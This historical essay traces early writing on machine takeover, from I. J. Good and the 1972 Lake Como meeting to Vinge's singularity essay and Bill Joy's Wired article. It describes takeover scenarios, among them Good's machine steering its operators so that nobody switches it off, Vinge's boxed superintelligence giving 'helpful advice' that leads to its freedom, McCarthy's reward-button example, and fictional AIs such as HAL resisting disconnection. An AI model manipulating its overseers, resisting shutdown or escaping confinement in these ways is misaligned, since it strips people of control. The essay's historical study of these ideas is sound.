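In 1970 Good wrote about the danger at greater length. *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), published in the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*, surveys the past and future of computers and includes a proposal for "press-button peace" through computerised international cooperation. In the abstract, Good also suggests starting an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980. He thought even a small chance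 of such a machine arriving soon justified starting.

Good also explained why an off switch might not be enough, in a passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes. The machine could recommend who should operate it, advise paying them well, and choose older men who didn't worry about losing their jobs. It could later replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. All but the last few steps are ordinary management advice, which people could accept without noticing that they were losing control. Turing had relied on people cutting the power at the right moment, and Wiener had doubted that they would recognise it. Good added that the people beside the switch might not want to use it. He concluded that people should watch the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians.

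The proposed association went further than anything Wiener had suggested about takeover, but nobody seems to have started it. The first organisations devoted to the problem were founded thirty years later.

### Who noticed

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often other writers cited the 1965 monograph before the 1990s, and few examples are known. Donald Michie, a friend of Good's from Bletchley Park and a leading British AI researcher, used it in 1972. Two years later Julius Lukasiewicz echoed its opening in an article, "The Ignorance Explosion", writing that human survival "may depend" on building an ultraintelligent machine early, or that the machine might take over and make people redundant. *AI Risk & Opportunity* lists no other such echo between 1965 and 1990, though that timeline would miss most ordinary citations. The monograph became much better known after the novelist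 Vernor Vinge quoted its central paragraph in *The Coming Technological Singularity* in 1993.

Good was too well known for obscurity to explain the silence. He was on the founding committee of Britain's AI study group, according to Alonso, a historian of the society that grew out of it. He also wrote for the general public. *Can machines become more intelligent than man?* (Toon, 2016) describes a 1965 *New Scientist* article in which Good argued against the common view that machines could never match human intelligence. Arthur C. Clarke put him into the novel *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), where Good and Marvin Minsky discover how to grow the kind of artificial brain that the murderous computer HAL has. The story introduced millions of people to a dangerous machine, but Clarke used Good's name to explain how HAL could think, not to present Good's argument.

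The idea of runaway improvement reached a mass audience in 1970, without Good's name attached. *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away, that it would then educate itself "with fantastic speed", and that within months its powers would be "incalculable". Minsky denied saying this. Muehlhauser lists several plain errors in the article, which calls Alan Turing "Ronald", so the denial is credible.

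Good's article was also badly timed. Muehlhauser finds that after about 1973 few experts discussed the possibility of human-level AI within decades, partly because the field's earlier promises had failed. An association to prepare for machines far beyond that level would have struggled to attract support.

### From "survival" to "extinction"

In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award, mainly for his wartime work. Barrat reports that Good wrote a third-person biography at the organisers' request, but that nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for about thirty years, gave Barrat a copy after Good's death in 2009. In the biography, Good recalled the first sentence of the monograph and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition meant that "we cannot prevent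 the machines from taking over", and he compared people to lemmings.

Barrat seems to be the only source for the wording. The award is real, and the biography quotes the monograph correctly. But Barrat is careless with some details. He puts Good in "Hut 18" at Bletchley Park instead of Hut 8, and dates the assessment of the Perceptron to 1960, after IBM had printed Good's report. These errors don't suggest that he invented a document, and he names the person who gave it to him, so the account is probably right.

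Good's change of view was smaller than the "U-turn" Barrat calls it. Good had mentioned extermination in 1959 and the uncertain sign in 1965, and in 1970 he described a takeover step by step. He gave up the hope that people could prevent one. His reason wasn't new either, since Cade had argued in a 1966 book, quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, that rival nations would hand their decisions to machines for fear of being dominated by others that had done so first. Good's explosion argument involves only a machine and the people who built it, not competing countries.

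## The 1972 Lake Como meeting and the first expert poll on takeover

On 20 November 1970 the American magazine *Life*, which had millions of readers, ran *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute in California. The magazine's contents page advertised "the fearsome reality of a machine with a mind of its own" (*Life*, 1970). The article includes the forecast of human-level AI in three to eight years that Marvin Minsky denied having made. The forecast takes up only one paragraph, and several later pages are about machines taking over.

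Brad Darrach wrote that governments would hand more and more of the economy and the armed forces to computers because they were cheaper and reacted faster. A computer that could write its own programs might then, without malice, cancel its instructions to protect people. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that the spiral of computers designing better computers "could get out of control". Nobody could safely unplug a system that defended the country, because the Russians would then have America at their mercy. Minsky supposedly added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

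It is uncertain how much of this Minsky said. Muehlhauser collected complaints from the researchers Darrach had met. One of them, Bert Raphael, said nobody had demonstrated anything to Darrach because the laboratory was changing computers at the time. Yet the article opens with Darrach following the robot down a corridor. Raphael also said many of the quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. The article shows what a mass audience read about takeover in 1970, but it is poor evidence of what AI researchers believed.

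Many readers already knew the plot from fiction. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), which became a film in 1970, the United States gives a computer sole control of its nuclear missiles. The computer links up with its Soviet counterpart, and when the two governments cut the link, the machines fire missiles until the governments restore it. Colossus ends up ruling the world, and nobody manages to switch it off. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), controls only a spaceship and kills most of the crew after two of them discuss disconnecting it. The last astronaut then switches HAL off.

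### Ten men at Villa Serbelloni

Donald Michie, Good's friend from Bletchley Park, ran Edinburgh University's department of machine intelligence. In August 1970 he began asking the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, to pay for a conference on the dangers of his field. In *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023), Rosamund Powell of the Alan Turing Institute used archives in New York and London to reconstruct what happened next.

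Michie had written nothing substantial on the subject, so he sent the foundation a 1971 paper by a former Edinburgh colleague, the experimental psychologist Richard Gregory. In "Social implications of intelligent machines", Gregory argued that a technology's important effects often have origins that nobody notices. Horse-drawn buses, for example, had led to poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, and the residents fell ill. He also imagined a machine judge, and argued that whether to use it was a moral question that measuring its results could never settle. The mathematician and broadcaster Jacob Bronowski, whom the foundation consulted, said that a conference of the same standard would certainly merit support.

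The foundation agreed, and the group met from 11 to 15 June 1972 at its conference centre, Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como in northern Italy. Michie had gathered nine other men. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, and Cordell Green came from Stanford. John Alan Robinson taught at Syracuse University and Peter Landin at Queen Mary College in London. Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, Peter Will at IBM and Takayasu Ito at Mitsubishi Electric. Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, was the only one from outside the field. Michie invited him as a "lay assessor" because Balfour took a personal interest in the subject.

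Gregory didn't attend. William Olson, who ran the villa, wrote afterwards that the group had "badly needed" social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers. A psychologist was at the villa, though: Michie's wife, Jean Hayes Michie of Strathclyde University. Michie insisted that she was a "bona fide member" of the conference, but Olson counted her among the wives as a "non-conferee". She doesn't appear in Green's outline of the discussions, so it is hard to tell what she contributed.

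The reading list was nearly as narrow as the guest list. Michie chose Good's monograph on the ultraintelligent machine, two technical papers that don't mention social effects, and a more pessimistic article by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT. He left out Wiener's 1960 article in *Science*, which discussed loss of control more fully than anything on the list.

### From "responsibility" to "implications"

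Michie originally titled the conference "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker". In April 1971 he described its subject as possible threats, such as unemployment, military dangers and damage to people's intellectual self-image. By the time the group met, the title had become "The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research", and the terms of reference covered good applications as well as bad. The change matters because it moved the focus from researchers' responsibility for their current work to effects that could be pleasant and could be decades away.

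Green's outline lists risks the group discussed, including "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems", the loss of freedom as people passed decisions to machines, and automatic city networks that disregarded human values. The group also worried about how people would use the machines. Computers might help "political megalomaniacs" or give elected governments better means of surveillance and persuasion, and countries might enter "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence". The outline separately lists the possibility of people merging with computers into "mixed societies", as something that might be good or bad.

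Michie described one of these dangers in more detail in the journal *Nature* the following February, in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973). He expected ordinary computing to connect the systems that ran a city's telephones, electricity, traffic, police and banks. Engineers would later add the ability to plan and make decisions, borrowed from work on robots for space and the oceans. City dwellers could then come to depend on systems that nobody fully understood or controlled, without any machine seizing control and without an obvious moment to object.

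Michie's remedies were audits of computer programs, programs to teach people how to use intelligent systems, and research on "program-understanding programs". He didn't discuss the difficulty that people would have to understand those programs too. Green suggested in his outline that the state should monitor access to large databases to guard against the megalomaniacs.

The group signed a much tamer statement at the end, which committed them to no action. It acknowledges "a wide range of increasingly important social consequences" from computing and automation, but says machine intelligence will need more time to develop to any significant degree.

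### Was it too early?

Before the meeting, McCarthy doubted that it was worth holding. On 21 April he wrote to Michie to explain the position he would take. He thought it was probably possible to make programs more intelligent than humans in every way, and that this might take five years or five hundred. A machine as intelligent as a human would soon surpass humans, since the next generation of computer would make it much more intelligent. But McCarthy expected people to build such machines by first working out what intelligence is. They could then program machines to give advice within fixed limits, with no desire for freedom or power. Decisions about how to use the machines could wait, because anyone able to build one would know far more about the choices and could also ask the machine. Powell quotes his prediction that "with AI we will understand the consequences of alternate policies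 much better".

A year later McCarthy repeated the argument in a memo, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973). He thought that ways to stop AI from getting out of hand should come from a better understanding of intelligence, so there was "little that can or should be done about this now". He also believed that nobody would gain from building an uncontrollable machine, even in a war, and that the main danger was "the bad guys" successfully using a controllable one.

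Powell thinks the group was "disingenuous" in claiming that it was too early. She points out that they speculated happily about the next fifty years and claimed ignorance only when the question was whether to change their own research. She also thinks they were protecting their funding. The British government's Science Research Council had asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research. Michie knew before the conference that the review would probably move money away from his work, and he added the topic of benefits to his agenda around the same time.

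The timing is consistent with this motive but doesn't prove it, and Powell says only that the review "might have influenced" the agenda. Michie's later behaviour also counts against the idea that he mainly wanted to keep the dangers of AI quiet. In February 1973, when the review was finished but not yet published and his department was under threat, he published the results of a poll that asked about machine takeover. He also tried to raise money that year for more work on the subject.

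The evidence for McCarthy is even thinner. Powell attributes the words "too early to speculate" to him, but she cites a 2016 book by the philosopher Margaret Boden, on the same page that Powell corrects for saying he refused to attend. His letter does support the gist of the quotation. He had an interest in playing down the danger, since his 1973 memo concerned American military funding for AI. But in the same memo he called theoretical progress "disappointingly slow" and warned that nobody could promise high intelligence by any particular date. Those statements were unlikely to help him get funding, so he probably meant what he said about needing a theory first.

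McCarthy's reason holds only if understanding comes before capability, a weakness he came close to identifying himself. In the April letter he described another route, a system that improves itself without people understanding the improvements. He warned that a machine built to make its designer press a reward button might control the designer if that were easier than pleasing him. He thought this approach could be dangerous, but that the attempts of 1972 were too primitive to worry about. Today's neural networks are closer to that route than to his own, and the theory of intelligence he was waiting for still does not exist. Good, who was also unsure about dates, had argued in 1970 that even a small chance of an early arrival was reason enough to start.

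### Sixty-seven computer scientists

At Como, Michie gave participants the same questionnaire on the first and last days. The questions were when machines would match the intelligence of an adult human, whether human culture would benefit or "atrophy", and whether there was a significant risk of an ultimate "take-over". He then put them to 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, in the earliest known expert poll on the subject.

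Michie reported that about half of those who answered the takeover question called the risk "negligible". Most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". Most respondents also thought that success in machine intelligence would enhance human intellectual and cultural life. Some of them very likely thought that machine intelligence would probably improve life but might take over.

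Of Michie's respondents, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that (figures are rounded). A majority thus expected human-level machines by 2022. That was too optimistic, but much less so than the forecast in *Life*. Muehlhauser took the figures from a table in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973), which also reported its own survey of experts on when various AI products would appear and whether they were desirable.

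The poll is weak evidence of expert opinion. Michie didn't explain how he chose the 67 people, how many he had approached, or how many skipped the question on takeover. One respondent might have used "negligible" for a chance of one in a hundred and another for one in a million. The question also had no time limit, so someone who expected no intelligent machines for two centuries could have called the risk negligible for that reason alone. Nobody seems to have asked how confident the respondents were. The *Michie Survey* summary by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, leaves open whether Michie ran the poll, though the archives show that the questionnaire was his.

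Michie presented the answers only as samples of "subjective opinion". Still, about half of those who gave an opinion on takeover did not dismiss it, which makes it hard to maintain that early AI researchers simply laughed at the idea. Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on the arrival of human-level AI until 2005.

### The study that Michie announced

Michie wrote in *Nature* that the Como discussions were an early stage of a study "expected to occupy a number of years". In 1973 he requested £4,000 for two years of work with the same group and outside experts on education and politics, subjects he admitted the group had treated only "superficially" in Italy. Balfour advised against it because there "seemed rather little support" from the other members.

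Michie then tried to bring the group together on the Greek island of Spetses in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time failed to find enough money and participants. As his colleagues lost interest, he invited the Oxford historian Michael Hurst and the Labour politician Shirley Williams. He raised the subject at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977, and at some point he proposed an undergraduate course at Edinburgh covering it. The long study seems never to have happened, though Williams did eventually join the board of an AI laboratory that Michie founded in Glasgow in 1983.

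### The Lighthill report and the first AI winter

Lighthill submitted his review in 1972, and the council published it the next year with replies, including one from Michie. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), he praised factory automation and computer use in psychology and neurology but was far more dismissive of "pure" AI research, including work on building robots. He was especially critical of Michie's work. The Royal Society also says the council had indicated fairly strongly what it expected him to find.

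Historians have often blamed Lighthill for the slowdown in British AI research that followed, as Jon Agar notes in *What is science for?* (2020). Some of the histories that Muehlhauser read say that the British government ended its support at all but two universities, and that American military funding also fell around 1973. This was the first AI winter, though accounts of its severity differ. Nils Nilsson, who had helped lead the Shakey project, remembered the years from about 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes", because the promise of useful applications kept money coming in.

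Researchers' expectations fell further than their budgets. Few still talked about human-level AI arriving within decades, which made takeover seem like a problem for a later century. Lighthill's criticism also damaged the department of the one researcher who was still trying to organise work on takeover.

### Joseph Weizenbaum's objection

The best-known attack on AI during the lull came from Weizenbaum, whose 1972 article Michie had included in the reading for Como. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. He was disturbed that people responded as though it understood them. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) argues that people should never give certain tasks to computers, however well the computers might do them.

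Weizenbaum held this view even though he saw "no way to put a bound on" the intelligence a computer might attain in principle, a statement of his own that he quoted in *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976). He argued that a computer would learn from different experiences than a person does, so its intelligence would always be "alien" to some human concerns. He opposed computer psychotherapy even if it "cured" people, since prefrontal lobotomy also "cured" certain disorders. He also worried about research sponsors, because the Defense Department was paying for work on speech recognition, which he thought governments would use for eavesdropping.

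In his review, McCarthy called the book's positions a product of "new left" ideology. He thought its first main point was that computers could never reason as powerfully as humans, which is nearly the opposite of what Weizenbaum had written. Michie accused Weizenbaum of "demagogy". Other reviewers were kinder. Bruce Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in his *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) that even readers who already understood computers could benefit from "the challenge to sharpen our moral criteria".

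In a review that he sent to the *New York Times*, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1976), who had worked on AI programs for chemistry, complained of Weizenbaum's "obscurantism" about the brain. But he agreed that people might come to solve problems with programs they didn't understand. He expected the most complex programs to grow from a starting design in ways that no author had written out, and he warned against trusting them merely because the design had been intelligent. Each would be an experiment, "to be validated only by experience". Relying on experience is sensible for a chemistry program, which can fail many times without much harm, but Wiener's example had been a machine that helps decide when to launch nuclear weapons.

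Weizenbaum's book held attention longer than the quarrel over it, and scholars were still rereading it more than forty years later. Not all of them approved, and Sarasin (2022) found its argument backward-looking, sweeping and contradictory. At the time, the book drew the debate away from takeover, because Weizenbaum wrote about what people did to themselves by treating human beings as machines, and his opponents answered by defending science. Boden's *Social implications of intelligent machines* (1977), which reviews the scholarship and has the same title as Gregory's paper, also discusses the threat that intelligent machines pose to people's concept of themselves.

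### An AI boom about narrow machines

Investment in AI rose sharply again in the early 1980s because of expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to a narrow task. One of them, R1, selected the parts for computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Japan announced a ten-year plan for intelligent computers in 1981, and the United States and Britain responded with programmes of their own. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

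Renewed funding for AI did not bring back talk of human-level machines. Muehlhauser judges that the excitement was mostly about commercial products, and a collection of published forecasts that he examined contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolated from the growth of computer power and had little to do with expert systems. A boom in AI is evidently not enough to revive the fear of takeover if the products can only do narrow tasks such as filling in order forms.

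Michie and Weizenbaum met again in 1984 on the British television programme *Voices*. The columnist David Tebbutt thought it "dreadful", with Michie looking smug and Weizenbaum defeated. But in *Good Data Going Bad* (Tebbutt, 1984) he sided with Weizenbaum, who believed that computer systems were already too complicated for anyone to understand and that nobody could dismantle them without replacing them. Michie wanted systems to explain their reasoning. Both men were still discussing a danger on the Como list, the loss of control over systems that people can't understand, though they now meant databases and expert systems.

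AI researchers had a more immediate worry, that excessive expectations could end in an "AI winter". Drew McDermott gave this warning on a panel in 1984, in the first known use of the term. The second AI winter began in 1987, when the market for specialised AI computers collapsed.

Film-makers, meanwhile, had kept returning to the subject. Robots kill the guests at a theme park in *Westworld* (1973), and *The Terminator* (1984) introduced Skynet, which starts a nuclear war against humanity. In *WarGames* (1983), the American military gives control of its missiles to a computer that learns by playing war games, and it nearly launches a real attack to win a game. Wiener had described almost exactly that danger in *Science* 23 years earlier.

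## Vernor Vinge's singularity essay and Bill Joy's Wired article, 1983 to 2003

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, and a problem with his stories led him to the subject of superhuman machines. If people were about to create minds greater than their own, he couldn't honestly describe an interstellar society a century later, because he couldn't imagine who would be running it. He explained this in January 1983 in *Omni*, a popular science magazine. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls the piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He compared the coming change to the centre of a black hole, because nobody could see into it or past it. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints the passage in its *Singularity* entry.

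Hans Moravec, a robot researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, was one of the few people in AI who still wrote about such machines in the 1980s. In *Mind Children* (1988) he said that they "threaten our existence", because even machines only as clever as people would have enormous advantages over them in competition. He wanted to build them anyway. He argued that humanity would sooner or later face a deadly virus, an asteroid or the expansion of the sun, and that only a culture that grew quickly had a chance of surviving forever. He also minded the prospect of replacement less than most people would, because he thought of the machines as humanity's children.

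### The 1993 essay

In March 1993, Vinge gave the idea its lasting form in a talk at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He described four ways such intelligence might arise. Engineers might build a superhumanly intelligent computer, or a large computer network and its users might "wake up". People might become so closely linked to computers that the combination counted as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the brain.

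Vinge had hoped that the human routes, which he called intelligence amplification, would be clearly safer, but he had given up that hope by the end of the essay. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that people had evolved to compete to the death, so a creature built from scratch might be kinder than an improved human.

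Vinge gave a range for his forecast because the writer Charles Platt had complained that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady growth in computer power, though he reported that experts disagreed widely about how much was needed. At a workshop in August 1992, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Most thought equal hardware was ten to forty years away, and a few suspected the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a factor of a thousand takes 15 years and a factor of ten billion takes 50, so these estimates run from about 2007 to 2042, a wider range than Vinge's. He also expected the software to need many false starts after the hardware was ready.

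Vinge described how his forecast, which runs to 2030, could fail. Hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s because people could no longer manage the complexity of the designs, and nothing would ever "wake up." Processor speeds did stall around 2004, but manufacturers kept adding processors, and total computing power continued to grow.

Vinge quoted Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion and took the mechanism from it. He complained that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". The complaint is fair to the 1965 monograph, the only work by Good that Vinge cited, but Good had described a takeover step by step in 1970. Vinge's contribution was a set of reasons why people would fail to keep control. Good had hoped that an ultraintelligent machine would be docile, but Vinge thought it would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

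Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules), had proposed confining superhuman machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge responded by asking readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters. Given several such years, Vinge argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom.

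The masters could ignore any advice they hadn't checked, but checking would usually be slow, and a machine whose advice nobody dared to use would hardly be worth building. Vinge's argument is weaker for problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify, such as factoring a large number, because even slow masters could get some use out of the machine.

The other way to keep control was to build rules into the machine's mind, like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, so competitors would prefer the dangerous kind. He assumed that owners would always value the lost ability more than the added safety. But a company or an army also wants a machine that follows orders, and might accept a less capable one to get it.

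Vinge also thought competition would prevent anyone from stopping it. "But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," he wrote, even if every government in the world were in deadly fear of it. He argued that all advances in automation bring such an economic and military advantage that a country banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Cade had argued much the same about rival nations in 1966. The argument works well for a single country acting alone but less well for Vinge's own example, because governments that were all terrified of the same machine would have a strong motive to stop one another from building it. He didn't discuss treaties or inspections.

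The essay is hard to classify as a warning. Vinge thought human extinction was possible and perhaps not the scariest outcome, since superhuman minds might treat people as people treat animals. He also described a golden age with immortality. He maintained that people would have to discard all their models of the world at the singularity, which leaves little basis for saying which outcome is more likely. Enthusiasts and worriers could both use the essay, but most of the people who took it up during the rest of the decade were enthusiasts.

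### The Extropians

The Extropians were a loose group, largely Californian at first, who wanted to use technology to overcome ageing, death and other human limits. The economist Robin Hanson was an early member of their mailing list, which started in 1991. Nick Bostrom joined as a student in 1995, and Eliezer Yudkowsky took part as a teenager. Only a few hundred people argued on the list, and their discussions would not show up in any count of newspaper articles, but several members did the main work on takeover risk in the following two decades.

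Vinge occasionally reached a wider public. In January 1995 he told *Wired* magazine, in an interview recorded by Elon University, that machines as smart as people would soon lead to smarter ones, which he called "the end of the human era". The most careful discussion of his essay was a small one that Hanson organized in 1998. Hanson invited 34 people to comment, thirteen did, and Vinge replied. One objection was that minds beyond human understanding would still be bound by the laws of physics and need the rest of humanity for physical power. This objection separates intelligence from control, which Vinge had tended to conflate. It would be reassuring only as long as the machines couldn't persuade or pay anyone to help them.

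Newspapers had more visible events to write about. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a computer that could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, thirty years later than Herbert Simon had forecast. That year Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, predicted in *March of the Machines* that intelligent machines would come to dominate people, and in 1998 he had a chip put in his arm. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil was far more optimistic. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he answers "Yeah, basically" when an imaginary reader asks whether we are risking the survival of the human race for the sake of expanding our minds.

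### Joy's three technologies

Kurzweil's book alarmed Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy had written an early version of the Unix operating system and co-chaired a presidential commission on information technology. In a 2011 interview for the Computer History Museum (2022), he said that people had written about such threats in the 1950s "but the conversation had gone cold".

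Bill Joy's article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" appeared in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. The issue went on sale on 13 March, and Markoff (2000) reported on the article in that day's *New York Times*. Joy warned about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which in his view were linked by self-replication. Unlike a nuclear bomb, which explodes once and takes rare materials and large facilities to make, an engineered virus or a self-copying machine could multiply after its release, and a small group might need only knowledge to create it. In Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy*, Joy said he worried less about a James Bond villain than about a "normal business venture" with an unforeseen, disastrous outcome.

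Machine takeover was only part of Joy's subject. He expected superintelligent robots that might compete with people for resources. He also quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who had killed three people in a campaign against modern technology. The passage, which Joy had found in Kurzweil's book, was about people drifting into such dependence on machines that they could no longer switch them off. Joy called Kaczynski criminally insane but "saw some merit in the reasoning".

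Self-replication explains the danger of machine takeover less well than it explains the other dangers Joy described. He compared a self-copying robot to a wild species such as the rabbit, which can overrun a country without being intelligent. But a superintelligent computer might gain control of human affairs without building a copy of its body. Because Joy treated robots as another self-replicating technology, he emphasized accidents and terrorism and said little about a machine's goals, which had been Wiener's main concern.

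Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop developing technologies that are too dangerous and stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons. That precedent is mixed, because the United States stopped making them but the Soviet Union secretly continued after signing a treaty banning them in 1972. Joy wanted scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics to help verify compliance. He told Markoff he doubted that anyone could restrain commercial research, though he had identified companies as the main developers of these technologies.

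### How large the audience was

Joy's article seems to have drawn a large and mostly friendly audience, though no count of the coverage exists. The *Washington Post* ran an interview within days, Joy agreed to write a book, and *Wired* gave about ten pages of its July issue to replies from 85 readers. The member of the Extropian list who reported this in *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000) had hoped the readers would attack Joy, but found most of them favourable. Many only praised him for raising the subject, which does not show that they agreed robots would take over.

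The excitement over Joy's article didn't last long enough to change the long-run trend. In Fast and Horvitz's count of *New York Times* articles, AI coverage rises steeply only from late 2009. But their method would miss articles about Joy that dealt only with viruses or nanotechnology, and there were probably many.

On the Extropian list, Clements (2000) expected Joy's article to be a "watershed event", but the mood was hostile. Fehlinger (2000), in *Bill Joy*, objected to comparing Joy to Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. Max More, the list's leading philosopher, called relinquishment "a utopian fantasy" in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* and thought that enforcing it would lead to tyranny. The Extropians were among the few people who expected superintelligence within their lifetimes, and most of them were looking forward to it.

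### Kurzweil's reply, and Brown and Duguid's

Kurzweil agreed with Joy about more than the press suggested. In *Promise + Peril* (2000), he wrote that the dangers were real and that he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. He and Joy disagreed about how much technology to give up. Kurzweil argued that nanotechnology was the result of making everything smaller, and that many separate projects were doing this, so there was no single programme to cancel. He said a broad ban would deprive patients of treatments and drive the research underground, where only terrorists would have access to it.

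Ray Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment. Engineers could agree, for example, not to build machines able to copy themselves in the natural environment. They could also make each machine get its copying instructions from a secure central server, so that copying could be blocked. He found some reassurance in the limited damage from computer viruses, which he estimated to be less than 0.1% of the benefit from computers and networks.

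These are sensible precautions against runaway nanomachines, but Kurzweil offered nothing specific against a third danger he had named, robots more intelligent than people that might not remain friendly. A central server protects only against machines that can't outwit whoever runs it. Vinge, replying in *Wired*, liked the idea of fine-grained limits but thought a ban was probably bad if enforcing it required the banned technology. For example, governments might need very powerful computers to catch people building such machines.

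John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, thought Joy had left out society's influence on technology. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they recalled that enthusiasts in the 1950s had promised a small nuclear plant in every home, but protests, regulators, treaties and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had slowed nuclear power "to a crawl". In their longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they noted that experts in 1974 had forecast 4,000 American nuclear plants by 2000, but there were about 100. Genetically modified food had similarly run into boycotts. They accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as though every step after the first were trivial.

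This is a good answer to the claim that technology has no brakes, and to Vinge's claim that nothing can stop it. But in their examples, protest and regulation took time, and some came only after an accident. People learned from Chernobyl because it was survivable. If the first serious failure put machines in control, people would have no later chance to protest and regulate.

Brown and Duguid based their argument about robots on the state of the art. They wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the common sense or language of a five-year-old, and that robots couldn't learn in any significant way. Artificial life, they argued, would remain more of a metaphor than a threat until it could take part in human institutions such as unions and committees. That was a reasonable description of robots in 2000 and a good reason to worry about other things first, but it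 is a weak reason now for never worrying, because computers learn from examples and converse fluently.

### The comparison with religion

The British astronomer Martin Rees took many of Joy's fears seriously, and in *Our Final Century* (2003) he gave civilisation no better than even odds of lasting to 2100. He took superintelligence much less seriously. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) reports that he placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe" and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take the faithful up to heaven.

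Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, developed the comparison in the journal article "Apocalyptic AI" (2008) and a book of the same name. He found that Moravec's and Kurzweil's ideas follow the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which people alienated from a corrupt world await a new one where they will live in purified bodies. In their version, the new world is computational and the new body is a machine. The likeness is real and also clear in Vinge, who closed his essay with a definition of God by the physicist Freeman Dyson. Joy made a similar charge against the other side when he told Walker that science and technology were "almost a religion".

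The singularity's resemblance to the Rapture does not settle whether the argument for it is true. Vinge, unlike a preacher of the Rapture, had named a hardware trend that would count against him if it stopped. The resemblance is still a reason for caution about believers' judgement, because people who badly want to live forever may be too ready to accept a forecast that superhuman machines will arrive in time to save them. This concern applies best to Kurzweil's dates and promises of immortality, and has little bearing on Vinge's doubts that such machines could be confined, since hardly anyone would find those doubts comforting.

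### Why no organisation followed

Joy had fame, money and a sympathetic public, but he founded no organisation to pursue his concerns. The end of the dot-com boom explains little of this, although the Nasdaq share index peaked on 10 March 2000, three days before the article went on sale, and the crash hurt Sun. The debate continued after the boom, and the Foresight Institute, the nanotechnologists' own organisation, was still reporting new rounds of it in August 2001, in *Issues raised by Bill Joy still being debated*. A lack of money does not explain much either, since Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, during the crash, with far smaller resources than Joy's.

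The attacks of September 2001 did more to shift attention away from intelligent machines. Sun had a floor in one of the buildings that collapsed, and Joy had a friend on one of the planes. He told the Computer History Museum that thousands of people then began to write about small groups using technology to do great harm. That was the part of his argument least related to intelligent machines. But the attacks can't explain why no organisation appeared in the preceding seventeen months, when he had the public's attention.

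Joy's dissatisfaction with his own remedies may be why he never published his book. In Wired's *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (2003), he said he had written two manuscripts by late 2003. The first was a wake-up call, "obviously not the book we need anymore". The second offered remedies, but he held it back because they didn't satisfy him. When Joy left Sun that September, ADTmag still described the book as forthcoming, but pbokelly (2003) quoted another reporter, whom Joy had told it was "in remission".

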